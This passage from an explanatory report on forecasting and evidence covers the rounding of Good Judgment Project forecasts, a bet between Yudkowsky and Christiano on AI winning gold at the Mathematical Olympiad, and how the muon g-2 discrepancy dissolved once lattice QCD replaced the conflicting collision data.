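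Poor calibration is often easier to fix than a lack of sharpness. In a longer series of 85 rain forecasts, Brier found that it rained only half the time when forecasters gave rain a chance of 80% or more, and 7% of the time when they gave it less than 20%. The forecasters were overconfident about rain, but they could tell wet days from dry ones, so a reader who knew their record could read "80% or more" as "about 50%". This kind of correction wouldn't help with a forecaster who says 30% every day, because the forecast is the same on wet days and dry ones.

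### Rounding off 888,328 forecasts

The last digit in a forecast of 73% may or may not carry information. Friedman and colleagues tested this with forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a team that competed in tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. The agency asked questions such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date, and worded each one precisely enough for judges to record the outcome. The data contain 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers on 380 yes-or-no questions.

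Friedman and colleagues scored the original numerical forecasts, then rounded them to imitate the vaguer language that intelligence analysts use and scored them again. Phrases such as "we assess" indicate little more than that a claim is probably true, so they amount to two categories. Low, moderate and high confidence make three categories, and official US guidelines offer seven phrases, from "remote" to "almost certain". The researchers replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category. With three equal categories, for example, every forecast from 67% to 100% became 83.3%.

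They then calculated how much worse the Brier score became on each question. The table gives the results for all the forecasters and for the *superforecasters*, the 2% who performed best each year.

| Forecasts rounded to | All: average loss | All: median loss | Superforecasters: average loss | Superforecasters: median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven official phrases (2015) | 0.7% | 0.9% | 6.1% | 1.7% |
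| Seven equal categories | 1.9% | 1.2% | 40.4% | 10.2% |
| Three categories | 11.8% | 7.3% | 236% | 54.7% |
| Two categories | 31.4% | 22.1% | 562% | 142% |

The superforecasters' average losses make rounding look more harmful than it was. A forecast of 98% for an event that happens scores 0.0004. Rounded to 83.3%, it scores 0.028, about 70 times as much, although both are good scores. A few easy questions can therefore raise the average loss enormously, so the median is a better guide. Even so, rounding to three categories made the superforecasters' score on a typical question about 50% worse.

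With seven equal categories, superforecasters lost accuracy in every part of the scale, though only about 2% for forecasts near even odds. The official phrases reduced accuracy less because they include narrow categories at both ends of the scale, where superforecasters made their most informative forecasts.

For forecasters in general, rounding forecasts to the seven official phrases reduces accuracy by less than 1%. But that figure applies only if readers know the official range of each phrase and take its midpoint. Kent's colleagues had not agreed on a range for each phrase, and a reader who takes "serious possibility" to mean 20% when the writer meant 80% loses far more accuracy than they would from rounding.

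Friedman and colleagues also estimated how finely each person could divide the probability scale. They rounded the person's forecasts into more and more categories until rounding no longer detectably reduced accuracy. The average superforecaster reached 11.3 categories, each about nine percentage points wide. The true number may be higher, because small losses in accuracy are hard to detect. The estimate suggests that a superforecaster's choice between 60% and 70% carries information, though a choice between 71% and 72% may not. Kent's first table had eleven phrases, so it may not have been too fine for the best forecasters.

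People who forecast more questions, worked in teams or had received an hour's training in probability could support finer distinctions. The result for the number of questions may be partly due to small losses of accuracy being easier to detect with more forecasts. Education and skill with numbers made no clear difference once the researchers allowed for forecasting accuracy, which suggests that Kent's poets may not be at a disadvantage.

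The participants were volunteers, and they made their forecasts an average of only 76 days before a question closed. We therefore can't infer from the study how much precision anyone can justify when forecasting events five or ten years away.

### Does a number claim too much?

The usual objection to exact figures is that they make a guess look like a measurement. Mark Lowenthal, in a leading textbook on intelligence, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". The US National Intelligence Council said in 2007 that it avoided numbers because they "would imply more rigor than we intend". Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) observe in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* that people often justify vagueness by saying that precise probabilities could bias analysts or decision makers, but have rarely tested that claim.

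The tournament results answer Lowenthal's question fairly well. For good forecasters, events given a 7 in 10 chance happen more often than events given 6 in 10. The results also partly support the objection, because many people who said 99% would have done better to say 93%. When Friedman and colleagues rounded the whole group's most extreme forecasts to about 7% or 93%, the midpoints of the outermost of seven equal categories, the median logarithmic score improved by 7.5%.

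Barbara Mellers, a psychologist who worked on the study, told the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum that concerns about false precision "can be real". She added that geopolitical forecasts are still less accurate when expressed in words or in too few categories, and that the loss is greatest for the best forecasters.

Overconfidence is a good reason to train forecasters and check their records, but not to hide their numbers. We know the 99% forecasts were too extreme only because people stated them as numbers. An analyst who wrote "almost certainly" could have been just as overconfident, but nobody could have measured by how much.

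A single figure, however, doesn't show how much the estimate might change with new evidence. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and further study before the toss won't change that. An analyst may also give a war a 50% chance, but expect to move to 10% or 90% when the next report arrives. The analyst can state the probability and, separately, how solid its basis is. In a 2017 report on Russian interference in the US presidential election, intelligence agencies stated only how solid their basis was. The CIA and FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". It is hard to tell whether they disagreed about how probable the claim was or about how good the evidence was.

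### Gold at the olympiad

Numbers also make it possible to compare two broad views of the future, although one result may not settle much. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance. In late 2021 they looked for a question on which their expectations differed, and chose one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The question was whether, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest would achieve a gold-medal score under its time limits. Christiano put the probability under 8%, and Yudkowsky put it over 16% (Christiano, 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*).

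In July 2025 an AI system from Google DeepMind did so. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the system solved five of the six problems within the time limit and that the contest's coordinators gave it 35 of 42 points. A comment on Christiano's post says that he confirmed the outcome.

Christiano had agreed to treat the two forecasts as 8% and 16%. The gold medal therefore favours Yudkowsky's view by 2 to 1, or one bit. Had no AI won gold, the ratio would have been 92 to 84 in Christiano's favour, or about 1.1 to 1. (A reader who commented on the post with an estimate of 30% beats Yudkowsky by nearly 2 to 1.)

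The result's bearing on the wider disagreement is less clear. Christiano warned beforehand that he was mostly testing an intuition about a field he had never worked in, and that the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in areas where many people already work. But he wrote that a gold medal would be significant evidence against a slow, smooth advance, and might raise his probability of a very sudden one from 30% to 50%. He would have preferred a larger set of bets. If each were independent and provided one bit of evidence, Yudkowsky would have to win seven in a row for the ratio to exceed 100 to 1.

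## The muon's magnetism: when the prediction's own error is in doubt

Physicists usually state an error for a prediction, as they do for a measurement. If the two disagree, the strength of the evidence against the theory depends on both errors, and the prediction's error is often harder to check. In 2021 the measured magnetism of a particle called the muon differed from the prediction by enough to look like strong evidence for undiscovered particles. It now seems more likely that the prediction was wrong by several times its stated error.

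### A slightly stronger magnet

The muon has the same electric charge as the electron but about 207 times its mass, and it decays after about two millionths of a second. Both particles behave like tiny magnets. A number called *g* relates the strength of the magnet to the particle's spin, and Paul Dirac's quantum theory of 1928 implies that *g* is exactly 2. The actual value is about 0.1% higher, because a muon constantly emits and reabsorbs short-lived particles that alter its magnetism. The *magnetic anomaly* measures this excess:

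$$a=\frac{g-2}{2}\approx 0.00116592$$

Undiscovered particles would also contribute to the anomaly. A heavy one would typically affect the muon about 43,000 times as much as the electron (Hertzog and Hoferichter, 2026, *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon*). A gap between the predicted and measured anomaly could therefore be the first sign of such a particle.

The prediction comes from the Standard Model, the theory of all known elementary particles and every known force except gravity. Hertzog and Hoferichter list the prediction's parts, given here in units of 10<sup>−11</sup>. All later figures for the anomaly use the same units, with the standard deviation in parentheses.

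| Part of the calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Electromagnetism | 116,584,718.8 (0.2) |
| Weak force and Higgs boson | 154.4 (0.4) |
| Hadronic vacuum polarization | 7,045 (61) |
| Hadronic light-by-light scattering | 115.5 (9.9) |
| Total | 116,592,033 (62) |

The total has an error of about five parts in ten million. Physicists can be this precise because electromagnetism supplies nearly all of the anomaly, and they can calculate its effect as a series in which each term includes another factor of about 1/430. The fifth term adds only about 5 units, so they can stop there.

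That method fails for the strong force, which binds quarks into larger particles called hadrons, because the later steps don't become small. The strong force affects the muon indirectly, as in *hadronic vacuum polarization*, where a photon near the muon briefly turns into quarks and antiquarks and back again. In light-by-light scattering, several photons interact through quarks. Hadronic vacuum polarization makes up only 0.006% of the anomaly but causes almost all of the prediction's error.

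### Collisions or a grid

For a long time, physicists calculated the vacuum polarization from measurements made in other experiments. When electrons collide with their antiparticles, positrons, they sometimes produce hadrons. Physicists used a formula to convert the rate at each energy into a contribution to the muon's anomaly. By far the largest share comes from collisions that produce two pions, the lightest hadrons. The Standard Model's prediction therefore depended on the auxiliary assumption that the experimenters had measured these rates correctly.

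The alternative is *lattice QCD*, in which supercomputers solve the equations of the strong force on a grid of points in space and time. Physicists repeat the calculation on finer grids and estimate what the answer would be if the spacing were zero. Until 2020, this method's errors were too large for physicists to tell whether the collision data were right.

In that year the Muon g-2 Theory Initiative, an international group of physicists, published an agreed prediction of 116,591,810 (43), based on the collision data. *Precision Muon Physics* (2026) gives the group's value for the main part of the vacuum polarization as 6,931 (40).

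### The gap of 2021

Experimenters at Fermilab, near Chicago, measured the anomaly by sending muons around a magnetic ring 14 metres across. If *g* were exactly 2, a muon's spin would turn at the same rate as its direction of travel. The anomaly makes the spin turn slightly faster, and the difference in rate is proportional to the anomaly. Muons decay into positrons, and the most energetic positrons tend to fly off in the direction of the spin, so the number reaching each detector rises and falls as the spin turns.

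Abi, Albahri and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 0.46 ppm*, combined Fermilab's first result with an older one from Brookhaven National Laboratory to get 116,592,061 (41). This was 251 above the prediction. The squares of the two errors add, as they did for Mercury, so the error of the gap was

$$\sqrt{41^2+43^2}\approx 59$$

and the gap was 4.2 standard deviations. By chance alone, a gap that large would occur less than once in 30,000 times.

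Roughly half of that calculation depends on the prediction's error of 43, which nobody could check by repeating the muon experiment. The table shows how the same gap of 251 looks if the prediction's error is different. The last column compares the Standard Model with a rival theory in which an unknown particle adds some amount, using an averaged likelihood like the one for Mercury. The average assumes a bell curve for that amount, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 250, which is close to the choice that most favours the new particle.

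| Error of the prediction | Error of the gap | Gap in standard deviations | Ratio in favour of a new particle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 6.1 | about 14 million to 1 |
| 43 (as published) | 59 | 4.2 | about 1,100 to 1 |
| 62 | 74 | 3.4 | 54 to 1 |
| 86 | 95 | 2.6 | 7 to 1 |
| 129 | 135 | 1.9 | 1.8 to 1 |

Doubling the prediction's error reduces the evidence from 1,100 to 1 to 7 to 1, and trebling it removes nearly all of it.

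A physicist might have generally trusted the 43 but suspected a fault it did not cover. If there was a 10% chance of such a fault, and it would typically shift the prediction by 200 in either direction, the ratio falls to about 10 to 1. Even a 1% chance reduces it to about 95 to 1. The possibility of a hidden fault limits the strength of the evidence, as it did with the eclipse plates.

### A better experiment

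Fermilab's measurements continued until 2023. Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2025) reported the final result in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb*. The result brought the world average to 116,592,071.5 (14.5), and the measurement's error was about a third of what it had been in 2021.

This improvement reduces the error of the gap between the measurement and the 2020 prediction only from 59 to 45. A perfect measurement would have left it at 43, the prediction's own error. Once the prediction's error is larger than the measurement's, improving the measurement does little to reduce the error of the gap.

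The better measurement would also have made the case for a new particle look stronger without testing the doubtful part of the calculation. *Reconciling the Standard Model with the muon anomaly*, from the French national research organisation CNRS, puts the gap between the final measurement and the 2020 prediction at 5.8 standard deviations, above the five at which particle physicists conventionally claim a discovery.

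### The collision data fall apart

By then the 2020 prediction was no longer the accepted one. In 2023 the CMD-3 experiment at a collider in Novosibirsk had reported a higher rate of pion pairs than earlier experiments had found. Its result differs from that of KLOE, an experiment in Italy, by more than five standard deviations.

*The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Theory Initiative responded. A panel of experts questioned the CMD-3 team about every part of the analysis, and "No pitfalls were found." The team had recorded 34 million pion pairs and counted them in three independent ways, which agreed to within 0.2%. But the Initiative found no scientific reason to discard the older data either. In 2020 it had enlarged its error to allow for a disagreement between KLOE and BaBar, an American experiment.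 With CMD-3 added, it concluded that the results could not be meaningfully averaged.

The Initiative therefore switched to lattice QCD, which gave 7,132 (61) for the main part of the vacuum polarization. (The 7,045 in the first table also includes some small corrections, mostly negative.) The total prediction rose by 223, more than five times the error of 43 stated in 2020. Errors in the new value may explain some of that shift, but even allowing for them, the two predictions are about three standard deviations apart.

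The most precise calculation now available is by Boccaletti, Borsanyi and colleagues (2024), *Hybrid calculation of hadronic vacuum polarization in muon g-2 to 0.48%*, published in *Nature* in April 2026. They used lattice QCD for more than 95% of the vacuum polarization and collision data for the rest, a low-energy part where all the experiments agree. Their finest grid had a spacing of 0.048 femtometres, roughly a thirty-fifth of the width of a proton.

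| Prediction | Measurement | Gap | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020: 116,591,810 (43) | 2021: 116,592,061 (41) | 251 (59) | 4.2 |
| 2020: 116,591,810 (43) | 2025: 116,592,071.5 (14.5) | 262 (45) | 5.8 |
| 2025: 116,592,033 (62) | 2025: 116,592,071.5 (14.5) | 38 (63) | 0.6 |
| Boccaletti and colleagues: 116,592,052 (36) | 2025: 116,592,071.5 (14.5) | 20 (39) | 0.5 |

### Was the new prediction fitted to the measurement?

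A prediction that moves by 223 and then agrees with the measured value invites suspicion. Brookhaven published its measurement long before any precise lattice calculation existed, so everyone involved knew roughly which answer would remove the discrepancy.

The version of lattice QCD that Boccaletti and colleagues used has five adjustable parameters: the masses of four kinds of quark and the strength of the strong force. They set these from other quantities, such as particle masses and the rate at which pions decay, so they had nothing left to adjust when they calculated the muon's magnetism. The result was therefore a prediction in this report's sense, although it came after Brookhaven's measurement.

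People who know the desired answer can still influence a calculation through their choices of which grids to include and how to extrapolate to zero spacing, and they may search harder for mistakes when the result looks wrong. A *blinded analysis* prevents this by hiding the answer until the choices are final. Stokes, Davier and colleagues (2026) explain in *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment* that, for the 2024 calculation, the team multiplied all the vacuum polarization data by unknown random numbers. The team removed these factors only after finalising the analysis and nearly finishing the paper.

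The 2024 result for the vacuum polarization was 76 (52) higher than the same group's 2020 result, which brought the prediction closer to the measurement. That shift would have been a reason for doubt if the researchers had been able to see their result as they worked, but because the analysis was blinded, they could not have aimed for the measured value.

Stokes and colleagues describe no such blinding for the 2020 calculation, which first contradicted the collision data, but they say its result surprised them. In *Muon g−2 calculation sets precision record and backs the Standard Model* (Dumé, 2026), team member Kalman Szabo says that their own bias was towards confirming the discrepancy, which would have been the "discovery of the century". Recollections like this are weak evidence, but the incentive he describes is believable.

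The dates help a little. The group released its first precise result in February 2020, more than a year before Fermilab's first measurement. Two other groups, RBC/UKQCD and Mainz, confirmed the higher value in late 2024. The Theory Initiative posted its new prediction on 28 May 2025, six days before Fermilab announced its final measurement. That six-day lead is weaker evidence than the dates alone suggest, because Fermilab had already published a fairly precise result in 2023.

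Better evidence comes from a comparison that doesn't involve the muon measurement. Lattice groups can separately calculate the part of the vacuum polarization that comes from a middle range of distances, where their errors are smallest. For the largest component of that part, Boccaletti and colleagues' result agrees with eight other lattice results to within one standard deviation, but differs by 4.3 standard deviations from a value based on the older collision data.

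Bias is harder to rule out in the decision to change methods. The Theory Initiative stopped using the collision data when the lattice results already agreed with the measurement, and we can't know whether it would have done so if they had disagreed. But the conflict between CMD-3 and KLOE was a good reason to stop averaging the data whatever the lattice results were, which makes the decision easier to defend than one based only on an unwelcome answer.

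### Hiding the clock

The experimenters needed blinding as well. Aguillard and colleagues had to correct their raw result for effects such as electric fields in the ring, and the corrections came to about four times the final error. Someone who knew the predicted value could have made the result match it by slightly changing these corrections.

They guarded against this in two ways. Fermilab physicists from outside the collaboration set the rate of the clock that timed the positrons and kept it secret. Each analysis group also worked with its own unknown offset. Near the end, the groups moved to a shared offset so that they could compare results, and two of the seven analyses then corrected minor issues that changed their answers by a few parts in a billion. Nobody in the collaboration learned the clock's true rate until every part of the analysis was final. Dyson and Eddington had no such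 protection in 1919, when they decided what to do with the blurred plates.

Blinding can't detect a mistake that everyone shares. Fermilab reused Brookhaven's magnetic ring, so the two laboratories' matching results are not fully independent. An experiment in preparation at J-PARC in Japan will use slower muons and a different kind of magnet.

### Particles to fill the gap

Theorists suggested many possible causes for the discrepancy. *The Muon Magnetic Moment and Physics Beyond the Standard Model* (2025) cites a 2001 paper in which Andrzej Czarnecki and William Marciano called the anomaly a "harbinger" of new physics, and a 2007 paper in which Dominik Stöckinger considered supersymmetry, a theory that gives every known particle an undiscovered partner.

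Hertzog and Hoferichter give a formula for how much a new heavy particle would typically add:

$$7.1\times k\times\left(\frac{1{,}000\ \text{GeV}}{M}\right)^2$$

Here *M* is the particle's mass (a proton's is a little under 1 GeV), and *k* measures how strongly the particle affects the muon. In a simple theory *k* is about 1, but in some theories it reaches about 160. The missing 251 could have come from a particle with a mass of about 170 GeV and a *k* of 1, or from one with a mass of about 2,100 GeV and a *k* of 160. Other values of *M* and *k* would have accounted for a gap of 100 or 400.

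So the discrepancy never singled out a particular particle. Like the repairs to Newton's theory for Mercury, most of these proposals were made to fit a number theorists already knew. They could still have gained support in other ways, for example if a collider had found a particle with the required mass.

The new prediction removes the reason for proposing such particles but does not show that none exists. The 2025 figures are about 250 times as likely if there is no new particle as they are if one adds 251. They are only 1.4 times as likely if there is no new particle as they are if one adds 100, because the prediction's error of 62 is too large to rule out a contribution that small. The calculation by Boccaletti and colleagues raises that second ratio to nearly 8, if its smaller error is right. Hertzog and Hoferichter say that the prediction must become about four times as precise to make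 full use of Fermilab's measurement.

### What is still unexplained

Quanta Magazine's *Physicists Solve a Muon Mystery. Now, Old Results Don’t Add Up* (2026) describes a puzzle that has moved from the muon to the older collision data. Boccaletti and colleagues' result for the middle range of distances differs by 6.2 standard deviations from the value based on KLOE and by 3.5 from BaBar's, but by only 1.3 from CMD-3's. That favours CMD-3, but it doesn't explain what, if anything, the other experiments did wrong.

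One possibility involves the extra photons that colliding particles give off, which experimenters must allow for when counting pion pairs. The CMD-3 team found that the usual approximation, which treats pions as points, was wrong by about 1% for the directions in which pions emerged. This error cancels out of CMD-3's total count, but related errors might not cancel in the method that KLOE and BaBar used. Physicists are still calculating how large the effect would be.

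According to Hertzog and Hoferichter, preliminary results from new data are mixed. A new BaBar analysis almost matches the old one, while results from SND, another Novosibirsk experiment, have moved closer to those from CMD-3. A group is also analysing a large set of previously unused KLOE data.

Physics World's *Muon g-2 achieves record precision but theoretical tensions remain* points out that if new collision data support the older, lower values, the discrepancy with Fermilab could return. Physicists would then have to explain why several lattice groups had independently reached the same wrong answer. Beltran, Conigli and colleagues (2026) have since made such a shared error harder to believe. In *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 from lattice QCD*, they used lattice QCD to calculate one of the small corrections to the vacuum polarization and found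 a conflict of 4.6 standard deviations with the collision data when CMD-3 is left out.

The proposed MUonE experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, may eventually decide the matter with a third method. It would measure the vacuum polarization by scattering muons off electrons, without counting pions. Its 2025 test run aimed for a precision of 20%, which is too coarse to distinguish the 2020 and 2025 values, since they differ by only about 3%.
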